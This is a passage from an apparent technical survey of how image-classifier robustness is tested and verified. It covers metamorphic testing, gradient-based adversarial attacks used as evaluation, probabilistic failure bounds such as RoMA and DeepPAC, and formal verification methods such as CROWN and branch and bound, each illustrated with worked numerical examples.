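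They then plotted the F-score against the strength of each perturbation and used the area under the curve as the result. The area is larger for a model that degrades slowly, but it can hide where the model fails. Suppose one classifier scores 1.0 without blur, 0.9 at medium blur and 0.4 at strong blur, while another scores 0.8 at all three levels. If straight lines join the points, the area is 0.8 for both. The first is better for a production line with little vibration but unsuitable for one with a lot. The area is suitable for ranking contest entries, but checking a requirement that limits the deviation at one intensity requires the score at that intensity.

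### Testing without labels

Metamorphic testing, which compares the outputs before and after a known change, doesn't require anyone to supply the right answers. Chowdhury and D'Souza (2026), in *SETA*, define a metamorphic relation as a condition on two inputs and the two outputs that the model f gives for them:

M(x, x′, f(x), f(x′)) = true.

Here x′ is the altered version of x. If a classifier is tested with a slight blur, the condition is usually that it gives x and x′ the same label.

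An object detector also draws a box around each object. Requiring identical boxes before and after a perturbation would be too strict, so Chowdhury and D'Souza require the two boxes to overlap sufficiently, measured as the area they share divided by the total area they cover. For example, if a box of 100 by 100 pixels moves 10 pixels to the right when the tester adds fog, the boxes share 9,000 pixels and cover 11,000. The ratio is 0.82, which passes if the threshold is 0.8. If the box also moves 10 pixels down, the ratio is 8,100 to 11,900, or 0.68, and the test fails. When the perturbation shifts the image, the tester has to shift the original box by the same amount before comparing, because the object has moved too.

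AIMOS, which CEA List developed within the Confiance.ai programme, automates these comparisons. The user picks a transformation, and the tool works out the output to expect. *CAISAR* (Girard-Satabin, Alberti and colleagues, 2022) reports a test of AIMOS on ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small neural networks for collision avoidance. The networks advise an aircraft to turn left or right, weakly or strongly, or report that it is clear of conflict. If the other aircraft approaches from the mirror-image direction, the advice should also be mirrored, so the test can compare the two outputs without anyone working out the correct manoeuvre. Average agreement by advisory ranged from 89.7% for "clear of conflict" to 99.8% for a strong right turn.

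CEA-List's *Can artificial intelligence models be trusted?* breaks down the results by network instead. Of the 45 networks, 42 were more than 95% stable, but the other three were 60% to 70% stable, which the averages by advisory hide. Each network handles its own range of situations, so the stability of the other 42 doesn't help an aircraft that depends on one of the weak ones. CEA-List also used AIMOS to rank Renault's weld classifiers by how stable they remained as the photographs became blurrier.

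Agreement, like local robustness, doesn't require right answers, so a network that always reports "clear of conflict" would pass the mirror test every time. If the relation holds, a disagreement shows that at least one of the two answers is wrong, but not which one. The relation can fail, because a road sign and its mirror image, for example, don't always mean the same thing. Mirroring a "keep left" sign turns it into a "keep right" sign, so a classifier that gives both the same label has made a mistake.

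### Searching for failures

Random draws can easily miss the single counterexample in the two-pixel case, and with thousands of input values they can have almost no chance of finding one. Suppose a classifier labels a 32-by-32 colour photograph "car" as long as a score is above zero. The score is the sum of the photograph's 3,072 values, each weighted by +1 or −1, and one photograph scores 1,000. A tester changes every value by one level, up or down at random. Most of the changes cancel out, so the score typically moves by about 55, the square root of 3,072. The chance that it falls by the 1,000 needed to change the label is less than 1 in 10⁷⁰.

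An attacker who knows the weights can lower every value that has a positive weight and raise every value that has a negative weight. Every change reduces the score, so it falls by 3,072 and the label changes, even though no value moves by more than one level.

A neural network has no single list of weights for its input values, but the gradient can serve the same purpose, because it gives a direction and a rate of change for each value. The simplest attack, the fast gradient sign method, takes one step:

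x′ = x + ε · sign(gradient of the loss at x).

The loss measures how wrong the model's output is, and the sign function keeps only the direction of each change. Every input value therefore moves by the full radius ε in the direction that seems to make the output worse. The gradient may change along the way, so a single long step can miss a failure.

Projected gradient descent takes many short steps and recalculates the gradient after each one. If a step lands outside the perturbation set, the attack moves it back to the nearest point inside. The Confiance.ai attack tool includes this method, DeepFool and NewtonFool. DeepFool repeatedly estimates where the nearest change of label lies and moves towards it. It looks for a small perturbation rather than working within a fixed radius, so the tester has to check whether the result is within the perturbation set. NewtonFool gradually lowers the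 model's confidence in its current label.

An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the model gives a particular wrong answer, such as labelling a dog as a cat in O'Reilly's *Chapter 4. Robustness*. For the welds, the dangerous mistake is labelling a defective weld "OK". This error has a cost of 3,000 in the contest's cost table, compared with 30 for labelling a good weld defective. A targeted attack that starts from photographs of defective welds and aims for "OK" would test for the dangerous mistake, but the contest's robustness score includes no adversarial attacks.

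A weak attack makes a model look more robust than it is. Suppose a classifier labels 950 of 1,000 test images correctly. A one-step gradient attack makes it fail on 150 of those 950, so accuracy under attack is 80%. A second gradient attack, with 100 steps and several random starting points, makes it fail on 450 of the same 950, so accuracy drops to 50%. Both figures are valid upper bounds on robust accuracy, but treating the first as the actual value would overestimate it by at least 30 percentage points. The ISO/IEC draft of part 3 measures adversarial robustness as the misclassification rate at a fixed maximum perturbation. It lists both gradient methods as options and sets no minimum number of steps, so two evaluators could follow it and report very different rates for the same model.

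Some models withstand an attack without being robust. If a model rounds its scores to whole numbers, a tiny change in the input usually leaves them the same, so the gradient is zero and gives the attack no direction to follow. Accuracy under attack then equals ordinary accuracy, however fragile the model is.

Testers can detect an attack that misses counterexamples by making the radius very large. If every pixel value can move by 128 levels, any photograph can become the same uniform grey image. The model gives that image only one label, so with ten equally common classes its robust accuracy can't exceed 10%. An attack that still leaves accuracy at 60% has therefore missed counterexamples. Testers can also run several attacks and count an image as a failure if any of them succeeds, which can only tighten the upper bound on robust accuracy.

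### Several perturbations at once

A model can tolerate perturbations separately but fail when they are combined, as with fog and motion blur for a lane detector in an example from Arif and colleagues. Testing every combination requires a run over the whole test set for each one, and the number of combinations grows quickly. Three perturbations with six levels each, counting "none" as a level, give 216 combinations, and four give 1,296.

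If perturbations acted independently, an engineer could multiply their effects. Three perturbations that leave 90%, 80% and 70% of answers correct would together leave 50.4% correct. This calculation fails when the perturbations interact, as fog and blur do in the example. TestifAI, the tool that Arif and colleagues built, therefore tries to learn the interactions from pairs. For three perturbations, it works as follows:

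1. It runs the model on the unaltered data (1 test), with each single perturbation at each level (15 tests) and with every pair (75 tests).
2. It uses the results to train a random forest, a prediction method that combines many decision trees, in this case 100. The forest learns to estimate how likely a correct answer is at given levels of the three perturbations.
3. It predicts the results of the remaining 125 tests, which apply all three perturbations at once.

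The engineer can then ask for the average accuracy in any region, such as "blur above level 2 and brightness at level 5".

Running 91 tests instead of 216 saves 58% of the inferences (runs of the model on one input). TestifAI can also process images in batches and end a test early when the accuracy of successive batches has settled. With early stopping, the total saving was about 62% to 83% on four image tasks, which included handwritten digits and traffic signs. On the fifth task, judging whether two questions have the same meaning, early stopping saved nothing further. Arif and colleagues summarise the saving as 60–80%. The saving should grow with the number of perturbations, since four would require only 171 of the 1,296 tests.

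To check the predictions, the researchers also ran all the combinations. They report an aggregate error of less than 7% for three and four perturbations. The error was larger in the region that matters most, where all three perturbations were at level 3 or higher. The forest was trained on none of the 27 combinations there, and its estimate of average accuracy was off by as much as 10.9 percentage points. More than 90% of the predictions for single combinations were within 10 points, but this includes the combinations used for training, which are easy to predict.

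Predictions with an error of that size can't show whether a model meets a 2-point tolerance. TestifAI is more useful for finding combinations that look dangerous, which the engineer can then test directly. A prediction also doesn't provide a counterexample, because nobody has run the model on that input. Arif and colleagues acknowledge that the method can go wrong when three perturbations interact in a way that tests of pairs don't reveal, and they found that adding a modest number of three-way tests improves the predictions. They also exclude gradient-based attacks, which have no natural scale of severity levels.

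Combined perturbations can also damage an image so badly that no answer would be reasonable. Arif and colleagues tried to filter out such images with an automatic measure of realism, but some combinations that left an image recognisable scored the same as others that didn't. The engineer should therefore look at some of the images before treating a drop in accuracy as a defect.

### Lowering the intensity after a failure

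Suppose the requirement allows accuracy to fall by up to 2 percentage points when images get 10% brighter. The model loses 2.6 points at 10%, 2.2 at 8% and 1.8 at 6%. An engineer following the Confiance.ai procedure lowers the brightness increase twice and finds that the model stays within the tolerance at 6%.

This measures the model's limit but doesn't satisfy the requirement. If someone chose 10% because the light in the factory varies that much, the model will still fail too often there. Awadid and Robert treat the requirement as satisfied only when the model passes at the initial intensity. A report that describes the model only as "robust to brightness changes of up to 6%" is therefore misleading, because it omits the failure at 10%.

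The ISO/IEC draft requires evaluators to fix the threshold before the assessment, but this rule is only a partial safeguard, because the engineer in the example kept the 2-point threshold and changed the intensity. Under the draft, developers "should" describe the type, variability and intensity of the perturbations at the start of the project and justify their description. In ISO standards, "should" marks only a recommendation, while the "shall" in the threshold rule marks a requirement. To close this gap, an evaluator has to fix both the threshold and the intensity in advance.

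Developers may still have good reason to lower the intensity. The draft lets them adjust the definition of the operating conditions during design, for example if the factory installs better lighting. The system could also answer "unknown" whenever an image is more than 6% too bright, though this would require more manual inspections. In either case, the engineer should record the original failure, write and justify a new requirement at 6%, and test the model against it, preferably on images that were not used to find the limit.

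Awadid and Robert's alternative is to keep lowering the intensity towards zero, whatever the threshold. This produces the whole curve rather than a single point, and it can expose errors that a test at 10% alone would miss, for example in a model trained on images brightened by exactly 10%. A requirement that covers changes of up to 10% therefore needs tests at lower levels too, even when the model passes at 10%.

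## How much confidence does a passed perturbation test give?

The confidence a passed test gives depends on whether the tester randomly sampled inputs from the domain, such as photographs from a production line, or perturbations around one input, such as noise patterns for a single photograph. A large sample of inputs doesn't make up for a small sample of perturbations, or vice versa.

Suppose an engineer draws 1,000 photographs at random from a production line and brightens each by exactly 10%, and the model's labels stay the same. Few photographs from that line are then likely to change label when brightened by 10%, but this test can't be used to estimate how many would change under noise or blur. If the engineer instead adds 1,000 random noise patterns to one photograph and its label never changes, such noise rarely affects that photograph's label, but other photographs may still be sensitive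 to it.

*Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning* (Zhao, 2025) defines two quantities. Local probabilistic robustness is the probability that a random perturbation leaves the model's answer for one input unchanged. Total statistical robustness is the average of this probability over the inputs the model will meet. The simplest way to estimate the average is to draw a new photograph for every noise pattern. Testing ten photographs with 100 patterns each is a poor substitute for testing 1,000 photographs with one pattern each, although both make 1,000 runs. If 5% of all photographs fail under every noise pattern and the rest never fail, a sample of ten has about a 60% chance of including none that fail. The engineer would then record 1,000 passes, even though the average failure rate is 5%.

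Even an accurate average can hide fragile inputs. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested a classifier of small colour photographs, trained in the standard way, by adding uniform noise that changed each colour value by up to about 8 levels. On average, 97.64% of the classifier's correct answers stayed correct. But only 89.82% of the correctly classified photographs had a failure probability of 1% or less, so about one in ten failed more often.

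### The bound for zero failures

Let p be the probability that one random draw makes the model fail. A draw passes with probability 1 − p, and n independent draws all pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the largest p for which a run of n passes still has a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. If all 300 draws pass, the bound is 1%, and if all 3,000 pass, it is 0.1%. If one of the 3,000 draws fails, the bound rises to about 0.16%. In the two-pixel example, where one image in 1,225 is a counterexample, a tester needs about 3,700 draws for a 95% chance of finding it.

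The bound holds only if the draws are independent and come from the distribution the claim is about. The 95% confidence applies to a single test. If each of 1,000 photographs has a failure probability of exactly 1%, about 49 of them will pass 300 draws without a failure. To bound all 1,000 at 1% with 95% confidence overall, the tester needs 986 draws without a failure for each photograph.

This method quickly becomes impractical for small probabilities. *RoMA* (Levy and Katz, 2021) cites aviation guidance that an extremely improbable failure condition should have a probability of at most 10⁻⁹ per operating hour. Finding a failure region of probability 10⁻⁹ with a 95% chance takes about 3 billion draws. *Towards Practical Robustness Analysis for DNNs based on PAC-Model Learning* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2021) gives a speed of 0.003 seconds per run for large image classifiers. At that speed,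 the draws would take 104 days for a single photograph. The aviation target also covers a full hour of operation, and a model that classifies ten photographs a second makes 36,000 decisions in that time. If any one error could cause the failure condition, the target per decision would be about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴, which would require about 100 trillion draws.

### Why random noise says little about the worst case

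For the photograph with 3,072 weighted values, random changes almost never altered the label, but an attacker who knew the weights could alter it at once. The same kind of classifier with 10,000 inputs, each weighted by +1 or −1, shows how much smaller the attacker's changes can be. Suppose an image scores 1,000ε and random noise changes each input by an amount drawn uniformly between −ε and ε.

The standard deviation of one such move is ε/√3, or about 0.58ε, and that of the score is √10,000 = 100 times as large, about 58ε. The label changes if the score falls by 1,000ε, which is more than 17 standard deviations. Hoeffding's inequality, a limit on how far a sum of bounded, independent random amounts can stray from its average, puts the chance of this below

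exp(−2 × (1,000ε)² / (10,000 × (2ε)²)) = e⁻⁵⁰, or about 2 × 10⁻²².

But to change the prediction, an attacker only has to move each input slightly more than 0.1ε in the harmful direction, since 10,000 × 0.1ε = 1,000ε. The model passes the noise test at radius ε, but it is not locally robust at a radius just over 0.1ε.

The gap between the worst perturbation and typical noise widens with the number of inputs. For d inputs with weights of ±1, the worst perturbation shifts the score by dε, while the score's standard deviation under noise is ε√(d/3). The ratio is √(3d), which is 96 for a 32-by-32 colour photograph and 173 for the 10,000 inputs here.

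Real networks aren't linear, but they show a similar gap. In the PRBench comparison, the noise test barely distinguished the ordinary classifier from a second one trained on adversarial examples, although the two differ greatly in the worst case. Under the noise of up to 8 levels, the second classifier kept 99.63% of its correct answers, only 2 percentage points more than the ordinary one. Under AutoAttack, a standard set of adversarial attacks, the second classifier was right on 46.34% of test images and the ordinary one on none.

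### Estimating rare failures with fewer draws

Multilevel splitting replaces one rare event with a series of common ones. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, adapted it to neural networks. They give every perturbed input a danger score, the highest score of any wrong class minus the score of the right class, so the model fails when it reaches zero. The method then works as follows:

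1. Draw 10,000 random perturbations and calculate their danger scores.
2. Keep the most dangerous 10% and note the lowest danger score among them. A random perturbation reaches this level with a probability of about 0.1.
3. Copy the survivors until there are 10,000 again. Move each copy by many small random steps, and reject any step that takes it below the level or outside the perturbation set.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, raising the level each time until it reaches zero. Multiply the shares that survived each round to get the failure probability.

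Nine rounds at 10% each multiply to a probability of 10⁻⁹. With 1,000 steps per copy, the nine rounds take fewer than 100 million runs, while plain random sampling would need 3 billion draws for a good chance of seeing even one failure.

Webb and colleagues tested the method on 500 properties of a small collision-detection network. Formal verification had already shown which properties had counterexamples. The method found a counterexample for all 172 that had one, typically in about 3 seconds. Plain sampling took about 3 minutes per property and missed the counterexamples for 8 properties, even with 10 billion draws. The method also worked on an image classifier with about 2 million parameters, where an estimate took 5 to 15 minutes.

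Any counterexample that splitting finds is certain, but the probability is only an estimate. It is unbiased if the danger score varies continuously and the random steps spread the copies over the whole region above each level. If the steps are too few, the copies can stay near their starting points and miss a separate pocket of failures. Adaptive importance sampling, a related technique, can fail in the same way with only two inputs. In one such example in *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025), the sampler missed one of three failure regions and gave a biased probability. Splitting would run forever on a model with no failures, so Webb and colleagues stop it at a chosen minimum probability and report zero, which does not prove that the model has no failures.

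RoMA needs fewer random perturbations because it fits a normal distribution to the model's confidence scores. For one image, Levy and Katz draw about 1,000 perturbations and record the highest confidence the model gives to any wrong label on each. They use the fitted distribution to calculate how often a wrong label would exceed a threshold, such as 60% confidence. In their worked example, the recorded scores average 49.9% with a standard deviation of 5.9 points, which gives a failure probability of about 4%. They don't count wrong answers below the threshold as failures, on the grounds that a system can warn its operator when confidence is low.

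RoMA's assumption that the values are normally distributed is a strong one, and only 1,282 of 10,000 test images met it at first. For the others, Levy and Katz transform the values and check again, and RoMA gives no result if the second check fails. In one experiment, it processed all 10,000 images in 37 minutes and gave a result for about 90% of them. Levy and Katz regard the check as guaranteeing sound results, but it can't confirm that the distribution is normal far from the average. An event with a probability of 10⁻⁹ lies about six standard deviations from the average, while 1,000 draws from a normal distribution rarely include one beyond four. In *Statistical Runtime Verification for LLMs via Robustness Estimation* (2025), RoMA's results were within 1% of an exact count for the networks on which the count finished within 24 hours. That is accurate enough for common failures, but an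 error of one percentage point is too large to distinguish a failure rate of one in a thousand from one in a billion.

Levy, Yerushalmi and Katz (2023), in *gRoMA*, extend RoMA from single images to whole classes. They draw 100 images per class, run RoMA on each correctly classified one and average the results, which takes less than 21 minutes per class. The images have to be representative of the class. For "airplane" they used only pictures of the Airbus A320-200, and this class got the highest score, 99.91%. Cats and ships got the lowest, 99.52%.

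Levy and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality to argue that, for every class, the chance that these scores are wrong by more than 5 percentage points is below 0.16%. They get this figure by assuming that each image's score lies within five standard deviations of the average, and they estimate the standard deviation from the same scores. A few very fragile images that the sample missed would break this assumption. If we know only that each image's score lies between 0 and 1, the inequality gives no useful limit for 100 images, and it would take 738 images to reduce the chance to 5%. The 5-point tolerance is also far larger than the 0.39-point difference between airplanes and cats, so it can't support their conclusion that airplanes are significantly more robust.

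### Learning a simpler model from the draws

Li and colleagues use the draws to learn how the network behaves around one input. Their tool, DeepPAC (named after "probably approximately correct"), records the scores at random perturbations and fits a linear function to the difference between each wrong class's score and the right class's. It then finds the smallest margin λ that covers every gap between the fitted function and the sampled differences. The fitted function's largest value over the perturbation set is as easy to calculate as the bound in the two-pixel example. If this value plus λ is below zero, the model passes.

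The number of draws K must satisfy

K ≥ (2/q) × (ln(1/η) + v),

where q is the allowed error rate, 1 − η is the confidence and v is the number of values to fit, including λ. For two inputs, two classes, an error rate of 1% and 99.9% confidence, v is 4 and K is 2,182. A plain noise test needs 688 clean draws for a 1% bound at the same confidence. For a 32-by-32 colour photograph and ten classes, v rises to 27,658 and K to more than 5.5 million. DeepPAC therefore fits a rough function first and then refits only the most influential coefficients.

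DeepPAC guarantees with 99.9% confidence that the classifier's output differs from the fitted function by more than λ on at most 1% of random perturbations. A counterexample can still lie in that 1%, so a pass does not prove robustness. But DeepPAC can find failures that random draws would almost never hit. In the example with 10,000 inputs, the fitted function would match the classifier and immediately reveal the harmful direction.

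Li and colleagues compared DeepPAC with PROVERO, a statistical tool that uses only the predicted labels, on 12 networks. In most cases PROVERO accepted a radius of more than 100 levels out of 255, even though a gradient attack had found counterexamples at smaller radii. DeepPAC's radius mostly fell between the largest radius a verifier could prove and the smallest at which the attack succeeded. On large photographs, DeepPAC used 121,600 draws per image and took 13 to 30 minutes.

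The method doesn't need access to the network's weights. Li and colleagues tried it on Baidu's online image-recognition service with a photograph of a dandelion and a radius of 5 levels. They used the fitted function to find a candidate counterexample, and when they submitted it, the service's top label changed from "dandelion" to "sky".

*PROVEN* (Weng, Chen and colleagues, 2018) uses the bounds that a verifier has already calculated to work out how likely noise with a known distribution is to cross them. This adds almost no computation, and it improved the certified robustness by up to about 75% over the worst-case result, at a confidence of at least 99.99%. Unlike the sampling methods, it requires a network that the verifier can handle.

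A bound can also come from the model's average loss. Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (2026), in *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, call direct calculation of the failure probability generally intractable and derive a limit for use in training. They express it through distances between probability distributions, but it simplifies to

failure probability ≤ average loss under noise / smallest loss at which the model errs.

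The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the right class. Every error has a loss of at least ln 2, about 0.69, because the right class then has a probability of at most one half. If the average loss is 0.01, the failure probability is therefore at most 1.4%. Showing that the failure probability is at most 10⁻⁹ would require an average loss below about 7 × 10⁻¹⁰, and an evaluator who estimates that average by sampling can miss rare, large losses that would raise it.

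### Is a small failure probability enough?

Webb and colleagues argue that most applications accept some risk and that a large network will almost certainly have a counterexample somewhere, so the verdict "not robust" doesn't distinguish a usable network from a dangerous one. Levy and Katz compare networks with jet engines, which are known to fail occasionally. Manufacturers calculate how often an engine fails and use that figure in a safety analysis of the whole system.

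Training for robustness to every perturbation can also lower accuracy on unaltered images. In the PRBench comparison, that accuracy was 94.85% after ordinary training, 94.17% after training with random noise, and 83.83% after training with adversarial examples. Robey's *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) therefore proposes training for robustness to most perturbations instead of all. But the classifier trained with random noise got almost no answers right under strong attacks. The one trained with adversarial examples also did better under random noise, and Zhang and colleagues cautiously suggest that separate training methods for probabilistic robustness may not be needed in practice.

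The argument for accepting a small probability of failure does not hold when someone can choose the input. Webb and colleagues acknowledge that their method may be unsuitable in this case, because the counterexamples may occupy so little of the perturbation set that random sampling never finds them. Even an attacker who knows nothing about the model can exploit a small failure probability by trying repeatedly. If the failure probability is 0.1%, 3,000 random attempts have a 95% chance of producing at least one failure, by the same formula that gives the tester's bound. Zhao accordingly links worst-case robustness to security and probabilistic robustness to safety.

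The main difficulty with natural noise is knowing its distribution. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness*, point out that evaluators rarely know it and usually assume uniform or Gaussian noise for convenience. They instead define a family of possible distributions and search for the one that causes the most failures. They prove that the resulting score lies between worst-case robustness and the score for any single distribution in the family. If the family includes every distribution, the score equals worst-case robustness, because one of those distributions always produces the same counterexample.

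The search was applied to a classifier of small colour photographs. The table gives the share of the classifier's answers that stayed correct, and its third column shows the lowest score from the search.

| Radius (levels out of 255) | Uniform noise | Least favourable noise found | Gradient attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 99.71% | 95.57% | 34.91% |
| 8 | 99.30% | 86.51% | 6.33% |
| 16 | 97.26% | 64.88% | 0.05% |

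At 16 levels, the choice of distribution alone raises the failure rate from about 3% to 35%. The true minimum score may be lower still, because the search doesn't always find it. At 16 levels, the search found a score of 76.27% when the noise could depend on both the image and its class, but 73.25% when the noise ignored both. The first family of noise includes the second, so its true minimum is at most 73.25%, and the search missed it.

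Natural perturbations may also persist across inputs. Levy and Katz mention scratches on a camera lens as a random perturbation, but a scratch stays on the lens from one photograph to the next. If one scratched lens in 10,000 makes a system miss stop signs, the average failure rate is small, but the car with that lens misses them repeatedly. A small failure probability is therefore most convincing for noise that engineers have measured in operation, that varies independently between inputs, and that nobody can control.

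### Why a failed attack gives no probability

If 300 independent restarts of a gradient attack fail, the 3/n bound lets the tester conclude with 95% confidence that another restart of the same attack on that model would succeed at most 1% of the time. The bound doesn't show how many perturbations cause a failure, or how likely noise is to cause one. A gradient attack may start from a random point, but its later steps are computed from the gradient, so the perturbations it tries are not draws from the noise distribution.

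Random noise and attacks can each find failures that the other misses. A misleading gradient could steer all 300 restarts away from a failure region that covers 10% of the perturbation set, while 30 random draws would find it with about 96% probability. In the example with 10,000 inputs, an attack succeeds at the first attempt, but random noise changes the label with a probability below e⁻⁵⁰. An evaluator should therefore report noise draws and attacks separately. If 3,000 noise draws and 3,000 attacks all fail to change the label, the bound on the failure probability under noise is still 0.1%, not the 0.05% that 6,000 noise draws would give.

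## How does formal verification prove local robustness?

A verifier proves local robustness by calculating how low the model's margin can fall. The margin is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class, so the classifier is right whenever the margin is positive. With f for the scores, c for the correct class and k for any other class, the margin at a perturbed input x′ is

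m(x′) = f_c(x′) − the highest f_k(x′),

and the verifier has to show that m(x′) > 0 for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε. A proof of this covers correctness as well as sameness, so the image counts towards verified accuracy. An engineer who wants to prove only that the label stays the same can put the predicted class in place of the correct one.

The verifier can prove robustness without computing the exact minimum margin. It only has to find a positive lower bound, meaning a number above zero that the margin cannot go below anywhere in the perturbation set. Attacks give upper bounds on the same minimum, because the margin of any image tested in an attack is at least as large as the minimum.

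### The ReLU and its two cases

Most verifiers were built for networks of rectified linear units, or ReLUs. A ReLU takes a weighted sum z from the previous layer and returns max(0, z). When z is positive, the ReLU is active and passes z on unchanged; when z is negative, it is inactive and returns zero.

A classifier with one input and two ReLUs is enough to show how each method works. Let x be the brightness setting of a photograph of a car, from −1 for the darkest version to 1 for the brightest. The score for "car" is ReLU(x) + 0.5 and the score for "airplane" is ReLU(x − 0.2), so the margin is

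m(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.2) + 0.5.

Below x = 0, both units are inactive and the margin is 0.5. Between 0 and 0.2, only the car unit is active, and the margin rises to 0.7. Above 0.2, both units are active, their increases cancel, and the margin stays at 0.7. The smallest margin is therefore 0.5, so the label is "car" at every setting.

Listing the cases works here because there are so few, and the network is linear within each one, so it is easy to minimise. But a network with n ReLUs can have up to 2ⁿ combinations of active and inactive units. Each of the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks has 300 ReLUs, which allows about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations.

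Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, stated that the problem is NP-complete. Roughly, this means anyone can check a proposed counterexample quickly, but no known method finds one quickly for every network. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, found gaps in the proof and repaired them. For example, Katz and colleagues had proposed guessing a counterexample and checking it, but hadn't shown that the guess would have a manageable number of digits. Sälzer and Lange instead guess which units are active and then find the input by linear programming, a standard way to optimise under linear constraints. They also proved that the problem remains NP-complete for networks with one hidden layer and one output.

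NP-completeness concerns the worst case. Many units in a real network are stable, meaning always active or always inactive over the whole perturbation set. Only unstable units multiply the cases the verifier must check, and a smaller radius usually leaves fewer of them.

### Interval propagation

The cheapest method carries a lower and an upper bound through the network, one layer at a time:

1. The setting x lies between −1 and 1, so x − 0.2 lies between −1.2 and 0.8.
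2. ReLU(x) therefore lies between 0 and 1, and ReLU(x − 0.2) between 0 and 0.8.
3. The margin is at least 0 − 0.8 + 0.5 = −0.3.

This bound is correct, but it is negative, so it does not prove robustness. The margin could reach −0.3 only if x were zero or less for the car unit and 1 for the airplane unit. Interval propagation does not account for both units receiving the same x. The bounds were exact in the two-pixel classifier because each pixel appeared only once. In a deep network, the same values feed many units in every layer, and the error tends to grow with depth.

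Interval propagation is the simplest form of abstract interpretation, a technique first used on ordinary software. The verifier encloses all possible values at one layer in a simple shape, then computes a shape certain to contain all possible values at the next. If the final shape contains no wrong answer, the network can't produce one, as Khedher, Awadid and colleagues (2024) explain in *On the Formal Robustness Evaluation for AI-based Industrial Systems*. Interval propagation uses boxes, which take little computation but lose every connection between values. PyRAT, a verifier from CEA List, uses zonotopes, which also record how each value depends on the input. Zonotopes take more computation than boxes but usually fit the possible values more closely.

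Developers can also train a network to suit the verification method. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, found that interval bounds can be quite weak on general networks. They therefore included the bounds in the training objective, so that training adjusted the networks until the bounds were tight.

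### Linear relaxation

A closer fit comes from enclosing each unstable ReLU between two straight lines. If z lies between l and u, then

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l) / (u − l), for any α from 0 to 1.

The upper line joins the ReLU's values at the two ends of its range, and the lower line passes through zero with slope α. The margin adds the car unit and subtracts the airplane unit, so its lower bound needs the lower line for the car unit and the upper line for the airplane unit. The airplane unit's range runs from −1.2 to 0.8, which makes its upper line 0.4x + 0.4. Therefore

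m(x) ≥ αx − (0.4x + 0.4) + 0.5 = (α − 0.4)x + 0.1.

| α | Lower bound on m(x) | Lowest value for x from −1 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6x + 0.1 | −0.5, at x = −1 |
| 0.5 | 0.1x + 0.1 | 0, at x = −1 |
| 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1, everywhere |
| 0 | −0.4x + 0.1 | −0.3, at x = 1 |

With α = 0.4 the bound is positive, which proves that the label never changes. Intervals could not prove this because they replace x with numbers at the first layer. The lines keep x as a variable until the end, so the two units' dependence on x can cancel.

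*Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) introduced CROWN, which applies this idea to deep networks. CROWN starts from the margin and works back layer by layer, replacing each ReLU with its upper or lower line according to the sign of its weight, until it has a linear function of the inputs. To minimise this function over a box, it sets each input to the bottom of its range if its coefficient is positive and to the top if it is negative, as an attacker would do with a linear classifier. The lines depend on l and u, so CROWN first has to bound every hidden unit in the same way. For smooth activation functions such as the sigmoid, it uses tangent lines.

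CROWN sets α to 1 if u ≥ −l and to 0 otherwise, which minimises the area between the lower line and the ReLU. The car unit's range runs from −1 to 1, so α is 1 and the bound is −0.5, which is worse than the bound from interval propagation. The rule is applied to each unit separately, without accounting for how the units combine. An older method, Fast-Lin, gives both of a unit's lines the same slope. For the car unit that slope is 0.5, and the resulting bound is exactly 0, just short of what a proof requires.

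Every α from 0 to 1 gives a valid bound, so a verifier can search for the α that gives the tightest one. *Fast and Complete* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) presents α-CROWN, which adjusts α by gradient steps, much as training adjusts a network's weights. The search can stop after any step and the bound will still be valid. In the example, the search leads to α = 0.4.

Linear programming can also find the best bound that these lines allow, which is again 0.1 here, but it treats the range of each hidden unit as fixed. α-CROWN can also adjust the slopes that determine those ranges, and Xu and colleagues found that this can make its bounds tighter than those from linear programming.

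### Branch and bound

The bound of 0.1 is still well below the true minimum of 0.5, because a straight line cannot match the bend in a ReLU. If the constant in the car score were 0.3 instead of 0.5, the smallest margin would be 0.3 and the classifier would still be robust. But the best linear bound would be −0.1, so the verifier would have to divide the problem.

With the original constant, we can split the range at x = 0. On the left, both units are inactive and the margin is exactly 0.5. On the right, the car unit equals x, and the airplane unit's range shrinks to between −0.2 and 0.8, so its upper line becomes 0.8x. The margin is then at least x − 0.8x + 0.5 = 0.2x + 0.5, which is lowest at x = 0. Both halves give a lower bound of 0.5, the true minimum. Tighter bounds like these take more computation per piece but require fewer pieces. Interval propagation would still give −0.3 on the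 right half and would need another cut, at x = 0.5, to prove the property.

Branch and bound automates this division. Li, Song and Li (2026), in *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification*, describe it as a loop:

1. Take a piece of the problem, at first the whole perturbation set, and compute a lower bound on the margin. If it is positive, this piece is finished.
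2. Otherwise, find the input at which the lower bound is smallest and run the real network on it. If the label is wrong, return this input as a counterexample.
3. If the label is right, choose an unstable ReLU and create two smaller pieces, one in which it is active and one in which it is inactive.
4. Repeat until no pieces are left. The property is then proved.

For the two-pixel classifier at a radius of 17, step 2 produces the image (83, 167), and running the classifier confirms that it is a counterexample. In the version of the brightness example with a constant of 0.3, linear programming produces x = 0, but the real margin there is 0.3, so this counterexample is spurious. It arises only because the lines are loose.

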